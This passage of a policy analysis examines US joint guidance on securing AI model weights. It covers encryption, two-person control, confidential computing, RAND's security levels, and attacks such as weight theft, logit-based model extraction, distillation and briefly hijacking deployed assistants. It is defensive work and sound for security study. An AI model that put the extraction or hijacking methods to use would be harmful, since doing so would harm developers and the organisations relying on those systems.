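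Protecting the weights protects only part of what the agencies mention, because algorithmic optimisations can also leak in other ways. These are improvements in method that let a developer get a better model from the same amount of computing. A thief who takes the weights gets the benefit of the optimisations in that one model, but mostly not the methods. RAND draws this distinction in its work on protecting algorithmic insights. Weights can stay on a few secured servers, whereas insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and can leak through something as small as a visible screen. RAND puts the gain from better algorithms at roughly a threefold increase in effective computing power per year. If that's right, a thief who has only the weights has a model that will soon be out of date, while one who also has the methods can train the next one.

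It is also odd to give these reasons to deployers, since the developer paid for the computing, the data and the research. If a government agency loses its copy of a licensed model, the company that trained it bears most of the loss. A deployer is more likely to protect the weights because of its contract with the developer, its reputation, and any records of its own that it has added to the model. Of these, only the added records clearly figure in the agencies' reasoning.

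Nearly all of these reasons concern cost and intellectual property. Judging models by capability, meaning what somebody could do with a stolen one, can justify a very different level of protection. Suppose a contractor spends a few thousand dollars training a public model to find vulnerabilities in industrial control software. The result would be cheap to replace, so its cost would justify little protection, but a thief could do serious damage with it. Conversely, a model that was very expensive to train two years ago may be no more dangerous than one that anybody can now download.

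### The warning about co-opted systems

The sheet comes closest to an argument from capability in its introduction, where NSA and its partners write that attackers who have stolen data and intellectual property in the past may now try to "co-opt deployed AI systems and apply them to malicious ends".

The sentence closely resembles one from Nakasone's speech announcing the centre in September 2023. According to the U.S. Army's report, he said adversaries who had used theft of American intellectual property for decades "will seek to co-opt our advances in AI" and corrupt its use, and that malicious foreign actors must not be able to steal America's AI capabilities. An adversary can co-opt an "advance" by stealing it and using it at home, but co-opting a "deployed system" more naturally means taking it over where it is, for example by feeding a military planning tool false instructions or using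 a company's assistant to search that company's confidential files.

The sheet's wording does not rule out theft, since someone who copies a deployed model's weights and runs them elsewhere has, in a sense, co-opted it. The agencies also say in their conclusion that security should prevent theft of sensitive data and reduce misuse of AI systems, and they immediately give weights as an example. A reader could conclude that protecting the weights is a way to prevent misuse.

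The agencies say that attackers may want to use AI systems as well as copy them, but they don't specify the malicious ends. They explain the importance of weights entirely by what went into them, and don't mention that a stolen model could help its new owner break into other people's computers. Less than six months earlier, the Biden administration's executive order had used offensive cyber capability to help define which models mattered. The agencies also don't suggest that a more capable model needs stronger protection.

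### Four cases

What the documents mean in practice depends on who holds the weights. The table shows this for four organisations.

| Organisation | Holds the weights? | Joint guidance that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital that calls a model through an API | No | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* |
| Contractor that runs an open-weight model fine-tuned on sensitive data | Yes, including a version nobody else has | 2024 deployment sheet, and the 2023 guidelines for the fine-tuning |
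| Government agency that hosts a licensed closed model | Yes, a copy of the developer's file | 2024 deployment sheet |
| Frontier developer | Yes, the originals | 2023 guidelines |

An intruder in the hospital's network would find no weights to steal, but might find patients' details in stored queries and answers, and probably an API key, the secret string that identifies the hospital's software to the model's owner. The intruder could use the key to run the model at the hospital's expense, and even to collect answers for training a rival model, but the owner can cancel the key. The Australian-led guidance suits this case fairly well, because its questions for users cover what information they give to an AI system and what the supplier does with it. If the hospital puts the model into a product under its own name, the 2023 guidelines also apply.

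A defence contractor that downloads a public model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on maintenance records for military aircraft is close to the reader NSA had in mind. The agencies mention fine-tuning in passing, when they tell organisations to protect the data they use for it. They evidently expected some deployers to fine-tune models, even though the result is partly the deployer's own work.

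A thief gains nothing from the public part of the model. The valuable part is the difference between the original and the fine-tuned weights, and it may be surprisingly small. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, the contractor leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W is 8,192 by 8,192, B is 8,192 by 16, and A is 16 by 8,192. W then contains about 67 million weights, while B and A together contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. If the ratio were the same throughout a 140 GB model, the additions would take up a little over half a gigabyte. A thief could copy them in less than five seconds over a 1 gigabit per second connection and download the rest of the model legally.

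The thief would then have a model that can answer questions about maintaining the aircraft, and could try to extract the records used to train it. How much the thief could recover would depend on the data and the training. The agencies' remark about sensitive training data fully applies here, but the one about the cost of computing hardly does.

A thief who steals the weights from the agency gets a complete copy of a closed model, as useful as one taken from the developer. The agency may also lose records it has added, but otherwise the main victim is the developer, which depends on the security of a building it doesn't control.

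The risk of theft grows with the number of customers. In a hypothetical case where 20 sites each had an independent 1% chance per year of losing the file, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A developer should therefore care about its least careful customer. NSA and its partners tell deployers to consider security requirements when they draw up contracts and to demand a threat model from the developer, but they don't discuss what the developer should demand in return before it hands over the weights.

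A thief who gets far enough into a frontier developer's network can take models already on sale, unreleased models and checkpoints of models still in training. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that the unreleased models are the real risk to American interests, because they represent the frontier and could strengthen China's military. The same network holds the code and notes that contain many of the insights RAND describes. A thief therefore gains the most by breaking into a frontier developer. For this case, the agencies refer readers to the 2023 guidelines, which give general advice on access controls and an instruction to hash model files.

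### The mismatch, and what can be said for it

The agencies thus give their most specific advice on weights to deployers, although the companies that trained the most capable closed models hold the original weights. Many of these deployers may have only open weights, which need no protection from theft unless the deployer has changed them.

The best defence of the agencies is that frontier developers can use the sheet too. A developer that serves its own model to customers has to solve most of the same problems as a deployer, and encryption works equally well whoever trained the model. This defence seems right for the machines that answer customers' queries.

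The advice is less convincing for research, because the sheet assumes a finished model that a few administrators look after. In a research environment, many people need to run, alter and compare models every day, and training software writes new checkpoints automatically. A developer that required two people for every access to any weights would probably halt its research. It needs advice about which weights to lock away, when to do so, and how researchers can work with a model without being able to copy it, which neither the 2023 guidelines nor the sheet provides.

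A second reply is that closed models are also moving to customers' sites, so deployers hold more and more of the weights that matter. There is some evidence of demand for this. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, reports that in December 2025 US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the military access to AI from companies such as Google and xAI. Hegseth later said the department would very soon have "the world's leading AI models on every unclassified and classified network".

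If so, the sheet was well timed, since NSA is responsible for classified networks. But a model can be available on a network without its weights being stored at the customer's site. They may be in a data centre that a cloud company runs for the government, or with the developer. Hegseth's statement is evidence that the military wants frontier models on its networks, but only weak evidence about who stores the weights. Even if a customer does hold a copy, securing that copy does not protect the original.

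NSA's mandate explains the choice of audience better than either reply. Its centre mainly serves national security systems and defence contractors, who are mostly buyers of AI. Nakasone had described a wider task, though, telling the National Press Club that the centre would help industry understand and prevent threats to its intellectual property (The Washington Times, 2023). In April 2024, NSA said it planned a series of guidance documents on topics including model security. It published the data sheet in May 2025, and in December 2025 it joined CISA, the Australian agency and others in issuing guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.

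That same month, Congress used the annual defence authorisation act to tell NSA to address theft from developers more directly. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires the agency's director to develop guidance for defending AI technologies from theft by hostile states. The director must identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, and the parts of its supply chain or development that would help an adversary make progress if the adversary gained access to them. The section covers development, which the sheet leaves out, as well as deployment. The director must publish the guidance and may share it with companies, but some or all of it can be classified, and the section sets no deadline.

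A related House bill, *To direct the Director of the National Security Agency to develop strategies*, would have required the centre to write an "AI Security Playbook" for systems that would pose a grave threat to national security if stolen, because they matched or exceeded human experts in fields such as biological weapons or offensive hacking. The sheet does not make this argument from capability. The bill also called for a final report within 270 days and an analysis of how far the government should be involved in securing the most advanced systems. Section 6601 omits the list of dangerous capabilities and the deadline, and describes the harm mainly as progress for an adversary or a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

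The US agencies have since shown that they can write for frontier developers. In a September 2026 advisory on distillation, described in ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, they told American AI companies to look for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription, to alter answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and to share intelligence with one another and with cloud platforms. These measures help a developer notice someone imitating its model through queries, but not someone who has already taken the weights. In November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still urging Washington, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, to treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

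## April 2024: the controls for weights and how they work

Model weights can be stolen in several ways. An employee may copy the file, an intruder may log in with a stolen password, or somebody may take a backup disk. Malware may read the weights from the memory of a machine running the model, and a customer may try to rebuild the model from its answers. In the 2024 deployment sheet, NSA and its partners recommend protections against each of these, but the advice is scattered across the document.

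For example, a defence contractor might run a fine-tuned model with 70 billion weights, stored in a 140 GB file, for 300 of its employees.

### People and their accounts

The agencies tell deployers to put the weights behind an access control system that admits only certain privileged users, under "two-person control" and "two-person integrity", without defining either term. In US government usage, two-person control means at least two authorised people watch over the protected material, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. Two-person integrity applies the same idea to storage and handling, for example by using a safe with two locks and letting no one know both combinations.

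For a file, the contractor would build the rule into software. An engineer who needs the weights submits a request with a purpose and a time limit. The system issues a short-lived credential only after a colleague approves the request. This stops both an employee acting alone and an intruder who has taken over one employee's account.

The size of the group still matters. Suppose each privileged user has an independent 1% chance per year of being willing to steal the weights. If any one of ten users can act alone, the chance of at least one willing thief is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If a theft takes two of them, the chance falls to

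1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.4%

With a hundred privileged users, the corresponding figure is about 26%, so a two-person rule with a hundred users could give less protection than no such rule with ten. The calculation overstates the risk by assuming that two willing thieves always find each other, but understates it by treating them as independent, because a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee can use that person to find another.

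The larger gap is that programs read the weights more often than people do. When the contractor's server restarts at night, it loads the weights through a program's account, and nobody is there to approve the request. An intruder who controls that account can therefore read the weights without a second person's approval. The contractor could require two people to approve any change to the program. The agencies ask for version control so that only validated code runs, which comes close to this, but they don't extend the two-person rule to code changes.

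The agencies also prefer attribute-based to role-based access control. Under a role-based system, everyone with the role "machine-learning engineer" might be able to read every model. An attribute-based system also checks facts about the person, the file and the circumstances. It could let an engineer read a model only while assigned to its project, from a company-managed computer, and during an approved maintenance window. This makes a stolen account less useful, because the thief has to meet all the conditions. But someone has to keep the attributes up to date, and the system doesn't control what an engineer does with the file after opening it.

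Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a password and a second proof of identity. In the phishing-resistant kind, a device holds a secret key and signs a challenge tied to the website's address, so a signature that a fake site obtains won't work on the real one. The agencies refer here to the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, CISA's voluntary list of minimum practices for critical infrastructure. In the goals, CISA (2023) ranks hardware-based, phishing-resistant methods first, codes or prompts in a phone app second, and text messages or phone calls last. The goals allow an organisation to use a weaker method if nothing better is available, but in the sheet the agencies ask for phishing-resistant authentication without offering a fallback. Even the best method protects only the login, and malware on the engineer's computer can use the session that follows.

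Privileged access workstations address that problem. An administrator uses a separate, locked-down computer for administrative work and another for email and web browsing, so a malicious attachment infects a machine that cannot reach the weights. CISA's corresponding goal requires only separate accounts, which an administrator could use on the same computer. The sheet requires these workstations only for administrators, so researchers with permission to read the weights could do so from an ordinary laptop.

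None of these controls detects a trusted person who misuses legitimate access, so the agencies recommend user and entity behaviour analytics, software that learns what each person and machine normally does and reports departures from it. If an engineer usually reads 2 GB a day from the model store and one evening reads 140 GB, the software should raise an alarm. It is much less useful for monitoring an engineer who loads whole models every week. It can also raise too many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of 10,000 daily file accesses, the security team would have ten to investigate every day.

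This recommendation appears only in the closing summary, which is also the only place the agencies mention insider threats by name. The body of the sheet does call for a way to cut off suspicious users immediately or, in a major incident, to close all *inbound* connections to the model. That would shut out an intruder logging in from elsewhere, but malware already on the server could still send the weights out through a connection it opened itself.

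### Encryption, keys and archive copies

The firmest instruction on storage is to encrypt weights "at rest" (while they are on a disk) and to keep the keys in a hardware security module (HSM). An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations with them.

A hardware security module (HSM) is too small and slow to hold or decrypt a 140 GB file conveniently, so organisations normally use two keys. A 256-bit data key encrypts the file, and a master key that never leaves the HSM encrypts the data key. The organisation stores the encrypted data key next to the file, since it can't be used without the master key. To open the file, a server sends the encrypted data key to the HSM, which checks that the server is entitled to it and returns the decrypted key.

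A thief who steals the disk or copies the file from the storage system gets nothing usable. The contractor can also log every request for the key in one place and refuse further requests there. However, an intruder who controls a server authorized to request the key can request it too. The HSM prevents the intruder from extracting the master key, but it can't distinguish the intruder's requests from legitimate ones.

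The agencies also suggest encrypting files in safetensors, the format without executable instructions, to protect "their integrity and confidentiality". Encryption alone does not guarantee integrity, because with some methods an attacker without the key can change the decrypted weights by altering the encrypted file. The contractor needs an authenticated encryption method, which adds a check value so that decryption fails if somebody has changed the file.

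For weights in transit between machines, the agencies recommend the latest version of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic. TLS prevents someone who taps the network from reading the file as it passes from storage to server, but it doesn't protect the file on either machine.

For each release of a model, deployers should also archive a hash and an encrypted copy in a tamper-proof location, and store the hashes or keys in a separate vault or HSM. A thief then has to break into both places. This protection fails if one administrator can log in to both, because the thief then needs only that administrator's account.

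The agencies also advise deployers to keep models and parameters in a version control system, which records every change. This helps with integrity, but some of these systems copy a project's full history to every user's computer, which could put the weights on dozens of laptops. The advice would be safer with a warning to keep the weights in a central store and only their hashes in the project history.

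### The vault and the highly restricted zone

NSA and its partners advise deployers to "aggressively isolate weight storage", for example in a protected storage vault, a highly restricted zone, or a hardware security module (HSM). The concept of a highly restricted zone comes from a 2021 standard by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Baseline security requirements for network security zones*.

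The standard divides an organisation's network into zones with different rules. The public zone is the internet, which the Canadian Centre tells organisations to treat as extremely hostile. A public access zone screens the organisation from the internet. Employees' computers and ordinary servers are in the operations zone, and critical services or large stores of sensitive data are in a restricted zone. The highly restricted zone is for safety-critical applications and extensive repositories of sensitive information.

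All traffic between two zones must pass through a zone interface point, a controlled connection that filters and monitors it. The highly restricted zone has no direct connection to the internet, so a request from outside would have to cross the public access, operations and restricted zones first. Every device on the zone's network must prove its identity, and administrators can manage it only from a dedicated management network. Machines inside the zone must not have a connection that bypasses the interface points.

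The contractor has to decide where to run the model. If only storage is in the zone, the weights leave it every time a server loads them. If the servers are inside too, the zone needs an opening for employees' questions and the model's answers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security acknowledges that network measures do little against an attacker who compromises a machine through a valid application interface. It also expects any malicious traffic inside the zone to come from staff or compromised applications, both of which remain a risk for a model server.

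A limit on outgoing data would help. If 300 employees each ask 50 questions a day and the average answer is 3 kilobytes, the answers total 45 megabytes a day. Sending out 140 GB at that rate would take more than eight years. Even if the contractor allowed ten times the normal traffic, a thief who used the entire allowance would need about 310 days. The limit would be less effective if the contractor had stored its fine-tuning separately as a half-gigabyte file, which a thief could send out in little more than a day at that rate. The agencies recommend network monitoring and firewalls that permit only listed connections, but they don't recommend a limit on volume, even though few controls are better suited to such a large file.

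### Deleting what is no longer needed

The agencies advise automatically and irretrievably deleting components such as training and validation models, or cryptographic keys, once a process that exposed them has finished. This leaves fewer copies for the other controls to protect.

Deleting a file normally removes only its entry in the disk's directory, and overwriting it is unreliable on solid-state drives, which often write new data to a different place and leave the old data in place. If the contractor encrypted the file from the beginning, it can instead erase the 32-byte key, which makes all 140 GB unreadable as long as nobody has kept a decrypted copy or another copy of the key.

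Using a different key for each release also resolves a tension in the sheet between keeping backups and deleting weights. The agencies recommend backups that nobody can alter and the ability to return quickly to an earlier version of the model, but a backup that nobody can alter generally can't be deleted either. With separate keys, the contractor can leave an old backup in place and destroy only its key. The contractor still can't delete copies that nobody knows about, such as one that an engineer made for a test and forgot.

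### From storage to inference

What happens to all this protection when the contractor starts the model?

1. The server authenticates itself to the storage system and fetches the encrypted file over a TLS connection.
2. It asks the HSM to decrypt the data key.
3. It uses the data key to decrypt the weights, which are now readable in its main memory.
4. It copies them to the accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. If each has 80 GB of memory, the contractor needs at least two for the weights alone, and more for the calculations.
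5. The accelerators multiply the users' text by the weights and keep the weights in memory for the next question.

In an ordinary deployment, the decrypted weights stay in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs, which may be weeks. The HSM is not used after step 2. An intruder with full control of the server can read the weights from memory without having to decrypt the file.

The agencies do recommend measures that make it harder to reach this point. They tell deployers to run models in hardened containers or virtual machines, which separate a program from the rest of the computer, and to install security updates for processors, accelerators and memory. A container can stop an intruder in another program from reaching the model. It protects the weights less well when the intruder gets in through the model server, which must be able to read them.

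### Confidential computing

In the sheet, the agencies ask in general terms for sensitive information to be protected "during AI processes", but they do not name confidential computing, the main technology for protecting data in use.

A processor with this feature encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The host computer's operating system and administrator can start or stop the virtual machine but can't read its contents. An accelerator with the feature blocks the host from reading its memory, and the processor and accelerator encrypt the data they exchange.

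1. The chips measure the software that is about to run by computing its hash, and sign the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This is known as remote attestation.
2. A key server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
3. If they match, the key server sends the data key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected virtual machine.
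4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them, out of the host's reach.

This could help a developer whose closed model runs at a customer's site. Ordinarily, the developer has to trust the customer's administrators not to copy the model. The developer could instead send the model as an encrypted file and operate the key server itself, so that the administrators could run the model but not copy it.

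Confidential computing does not protect against flaws in the approved software. If a flaw in the model server lets an intruder run commands inside the virtual machine, the intruder can read the weights like any other program there. Attestation would still succeed, because the hash shows only which software started, not whether it has flaws. Confidential computing also does not stop customers from collecting the model's answers.

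When the agencies published the sheet, protected processors had been on sale for years, but protected accelerators were only just reaching customers, which may explain the omission. Nvidia had introduced the feature with its H100 chip. By 2025, Microsoft and Google were renting out virtual machines with protected accelerators, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips extended the encryption to the links between accelerators. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin systems would protect a whole rack of processors and accelerators together, which matters for large models because they have to be spread over many chips.

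In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that involves connecting equipment worth less than $1,000 to a server's memory. They recovered secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation, and showed that this also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's accelerators. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their designs. A remote attacker can't connect equipment to a server, but the people who run the data center can, and they are the people a developer would most want to keep from copying its weights. Protecting weights from them with confidential computing therefore still requires locked rooms and trusted staff.

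### Radios, ports and unintended signals

The agencies say deployers should protect the hardware that stores weights "as feasible", for example by disabling communication features the machine doesn't need. These might include wireless chips, spare network sockets, USB ports and remote-maintenance functions. An intruder could use any of them to get in or to copy the weights out. One of CISA's goals, then numbered 2.V, covers unauthorised portable devices, partly to prevent data exfiltration. The agencies don't cite it, although a 140 GB weights file fits easily on a portable drive. Disabling unneeded features still leaves open the connection that the server needs for its work.

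The guidance's other example is protection against "emanation or side channel techniques". Electronic equipment gives off faint electromagnetic signals that vary with what it is doing, and someone with a sensitive receiver nearby may be able to infer something about the data. The usual defences are shielding, filters on power and data cables, and enough distance from anywhere an outsider can reach. A side channel is any such indirect trace of a computation, including how long it takes, how much power it uses, or how it affects a memory cache shared with another program. Deployers can reduce these traces by running the model on its own machine and using cryptographic software whose timing does not depend on the key.

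It is unclear how much these techniques threaten the weights themselves. In their review of earlier work, Carlini and colleagues mention a 2020 study in which an attacker who shared a server with a language model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers. Those sizes reveal part of the architecture but none of the weights. The size of the weights is another obstacle for an attacker. A side channel that leaked 1,000 bits per second would expose a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second, but 140 GB, or 1.12 trillion bits, would take about 35 years. Side-channel protection is therefore probably most valuable for the keys. Someone who obtains the data key this way still has to steal the encrypted file, but can then read all of it.

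### Interfaces and the confusion over inversion

In the remaining bullet point under "Protect model weights", the agencies ask deployers to harden the interfaces for accessing weights, so that exfiltration takes more effort. For example, they suggest that APIs return only the data a task needs, "to inhibit model inversion".

The example doesn't fit the instruction well. Model inversion recovers training data from a model's outputs, and model extraction rebuilds the weights from them. Neither involves an interface for accessing weights, which is an internal one, such as the service a server uses to fetch the weights file from storage. A deployer could follow the example exactly by trimming the answers that employees see, and still leave the storage service open to every program on the network.

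Returning less data is still good advice, and it makes extraction harder as well as inversion. In March 2024, a month before the sheet, Carlini and colleagues described how they had extracted the final weight matrix from two small OpenAI models. Their method worked backwards from the model's output. Older methods worked forwards from the input, which was impractical for production language models because of their size, their more complicated components and the limited precision of their outputs.

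Their method relies on the last table, W, producing many more scores (one per token) than the model's internal list has numbers:

scores = W · (internal list)

Suppose the internal list has two numbers, a and b, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the table turns (a, b) into the scores (a, b, a + b). The third score is always the sum of the first two, whatever the user asks. If each set of three scores is plotted as a point, all the points lie on a plane, and anyone who sees enough of them can tell that the internal list has two numbers. They can also work out W from the plane's orientation, except for a transformation that no observer of the scores can determine.

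The same holds in larger models. When the researchers tested their method on Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the number of independent directions in the scores stopped growing at 2,048, the length of the model's internal list. For five of the six open models they tested, their estimate was within one of the true length. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, and the model turned out to effectively use only 757 of its dimensions.

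The last table is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, one of the models the researchers tested, it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. The researchers found the result surprising mainly because it was possible to steal any weights from a production model at all.

The researchers had OpenAI's approval before extracting the weights and deleted the data afterwards. They also warned every service they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack depended on optional features that exposed more about the scores than most customers need, which supports the agencies' advice to return only what a task requires.

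Researchers have also stolen other isolated parts of language models. According to *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), these include the decoding algorithm, which picks the next token.

Text alone reveals far less about a model's weights than scores do. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an API that returns every score supplies 100,000 numbers per token of output, while the text supplies only one choice out of 100,000, or at most 17 bits of information. Recovering 1.12 trillion bits of weights exactly from text alone would take at least 66 billion tokens of output, assuming the weights can't be compressed. The real number would be far higher, because ordinary text is predictable and carries much less than 17 bits per token.

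Distillation avoids this limit because it trains an imitation on the text that customers pay for and doesn't need the exact weights. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. The larger campaigns that Anthropic and the US agencies described in 2026 used thousands of accounts, which allowed the operators to spread out their queries.

Returning minimal data does little against distillation, since a provider can't withhold the answer. The agencies' advice on monitoring is more relevant. They tell deployers to watch for attempts to "aggregate inference responses", which describes distillation fairly well, and for very frequent or repetitive inputs. The contractor can manage this because it knows all 300 users, and one who asked 10,000 questions a day would stand out. A company with millions of anonymous customers can rely on monitoring much less.

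### The links to CISA's performance goals

NSA and its partners cite the Cybersecurity Performance Goals by number in many of their recommendations. They describe the goals as a minimum that CISA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommend to every organisation. In most cases the goals are much less demanding than the advice on weights, although the citations may give the impression that the goals already contain that advice.

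CISA has also renumbered the goals twice. CISA (2023) reordered them in March, five months after their first release, to match the institute's wider security framework. The sheet uses the numbers from that edition. CISA's *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2025), released that December as version 2.0, changed the numbers again.

| Recommendation in the sheet | Goal cited | What the goal asked for in 2023 | Number in version 2.0 |
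|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person access to weights | 2.E | Separate accounts for administrators, regular review of privileges | 3.G |
| Protected boundaries and firewall lists | 2.F | Connections to industrial control networks blocked unless explicitly allowed | 3.I |
| Phishing-resistant MFA | 2.H | The strongest method available for each asset | 3.F |
| Encryption in transit | 2.K | Up-to-date TLS where technically feasible | 3.K |
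| Encryption at rest, keys in an HSM, isolated storage | 2.L | No sensitive data in plain text, access only for authorised users | 3.K |
| Incident detection | 3.A | A list of relevant threats and the ability to detect them | Merged into 4.B |

The old goal numbers do not match the new edition. Goal 2.E, which the agencies cite for two-person control, now covers documenting a network's layout, and 2.H, 2.K and 2.L no longer exist.

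The new edition is slightly closer to the sheet. Under Goal 3.G, organisations should now divide responsibilities among several people. This is the idea behind two-person control, but the goal does not require two people for any single action. Under Goal 3.K, organisations should identify critical files, including trade secrets, and protect them at rest and in transit. That would cover most closed weights, but CISA's examples are files such as engineering drawings and historical production data.

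The goals remain voluntary, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure*, and are meant to be affordable for small organisations. CISA leaves out "zero trust" because many small organisations would struggle with it. Under this approach, an organisation assumes that intruders are already inside and checks every request. The sheet, which CISA co-wrote, tells deployers to adopt zero trust. An organisation could therefore meet every goal and still fall well short of what the sheet recommends.

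### How much the wording requires

The agencies firmly recommend that deployers encrypt weights at rest, keep the keys in an HSM, and require MFA and dedicated workstations for administrators. They recommend hardware protection only "as feasible" and prefer attribute-based access "where feasible". Each of the three bullet points under "Protect model weights" has a general instruction followed by measures introduced with "for example". The guidance also offers two-person control as an example.

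A deployer could therefore decide that its storage is isolated aggressively enough without a vault, a restricted zone or an HSM, and still claim to follow the sheet. The agencies also set no thresholds. They don't say how many privileged users are too many, how much outgoing data should raise an alarm, or how valuable a model has to be to justify two-person control.

Some vagueness is reasonable in advice for organisations as different as a ministry and a parts manufacturer, but general guidance can still include numbers. In its 2023 goals, CISA suggested alerting the security team after, for instance, five failed logins in two minutes, and version 2.0 calls for quarterly reviews of access permissions. Similar figures for weights, even as examples, would have helped security managers check their controls and auditors decide what to ask.

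| Control | Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Few privileged users, two-person rule | Stops a lone insider or a thief with one stolen account | Two people can collude, and servers load weights without human approval |
| Attribute-based access | Refuses requests from the wrong person, device or project | No control over the file once someone has opened it |
| Phishing-resistant MFA | Makes a stolen password useless by itself | Malware can use a session after login |
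| Privileged access workstations | Keep malware from email and the web away from administrators' accounts | Required only for administrators |
| Behaviour analytics | Detects unusual copying, including by insiders | Routine access can look the same as theft |
| Encryption at rest with keys in an HSM | Makes stolen disks and copied files unreadable | A running model normally holds decrypted weights |
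| Encryption in transit | Stops eavesdropping between storage and server | Protects nothing at either end |
| Encrypted archive, keys elsewhere | Forces a thief to break into two places | Fails if one account can reach both |
| Vault or highly restricted zone | Cuts storage off from the internet and most staff | Approved connections remain open to abuse |
| Containers and virtual machines | Separate the model from other programs | The model server itself can still read the weights |
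| Secure deletion | Removes copies that nobody needs | Misses copies that nobody has recorded |
| Disabling unneeded hardware features | Removes ways into and out of the machine | The working network connection stays |
| Protection from emanations and side channels | Prevents leaks, above all of keys | Recommended only "as feasible" |
| Minimal API answers | Make extraction and inversion harder | Do little against distillation |

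## May 2024: which attackers the recommended controls could stop

NSA and its partners tell deployers to weigh the advice in the 2024 deployment sheet against their own "threat profile", because attackers differ in skill and method. They don't explain how to draw up such a profile. They also don't say which controls would stop an amateur hacker and which would stop a foreign intelligence service, so a deployer who follows all of the advice still doesn't know which attackers the weights are safe from.

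About six weeks later, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which offers a scale that addresses this problem. They wrote the report mainly for frontier developers.

The agencies seem to have known some of this work. Both documents give nearly the same reasons for protecting weights, including the phrase "uniquely represent", and both argue that defences must be comprehensive because attacks are varied. RAND had published an interim report in 2023, so NSA and its partners probably borrowed from that or from a draft, although they don't cite RAND. If so, they adopted its reasons for protecting weights but didn't give readers a grading of attackers.

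### How RAND built its scale

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, though the count in the report's conclusion is 31. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The rest were six government specialists in national security, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

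The researchers used the interviews and published sources to compile 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights. They sorted these into nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, breaking the access control system, bypassing it, AI-specific attacks such as extraction, reaching isolated networks or intercepting signals, gaining physical access, attacking through supply chains, and human intelligence such as bribery. They included an attack if they found a real case, if several experts vouched for cases that are not public, or if most experts who commented thought it new but likely.

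The researchers then defined five classes of attacker and asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed with each attack. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), with each point covering a range of 20 percentage points. Here are the scores Nevo and colleagues report for seven of the 38 attacks.

| Attack | Amateur | Lone professional | Crime group or insider | Leading state, standard operation | Top state, top priority |
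|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Known flaws the victim has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side channels and emanations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In these scores, an attack counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, whether or not the attacker obtains them. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with ordinary security. They are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed much more about states than about weaker attackers.

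RAND used the scores to sort protective measures into levels. It generally placed a measure in the lowest level whose attackers had more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the attack that the measure is meant to prevent. The researchers then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

### The five security levels

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Size of the operation | Budget, up to |
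|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with access and far fewer resources | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, with state support | $10 million |
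| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | $1 billion |

RAND says that a system at any of the first four levels can "likely thwart" most attackers in the corresponding class. For SL5, it says only that one could plausibly make that claim. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

The boundary between SL2 and SL3 matters most for an ordinary deployer, because SL2 does not cover insiders. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system.

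The budgets can overstate the cost of an additional attack, because a state that has already paid for a stock of unknown software flaws can use them against another company at little extra cost. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations per year.

RAND does not say which security level a given model needs, only that the choice depends on what the model can do, whether those abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether others can get the same abilities elsewhere. The agencies left this argument from capability out of the sheet.

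### What RAND recommends, and what SL5 would take

RAND names eight urgent priorities for frontier developers, and thought in 2024 that developers could achieve most of them within about a year:

- a security plan based on a comprehensive account of the threats to the weights
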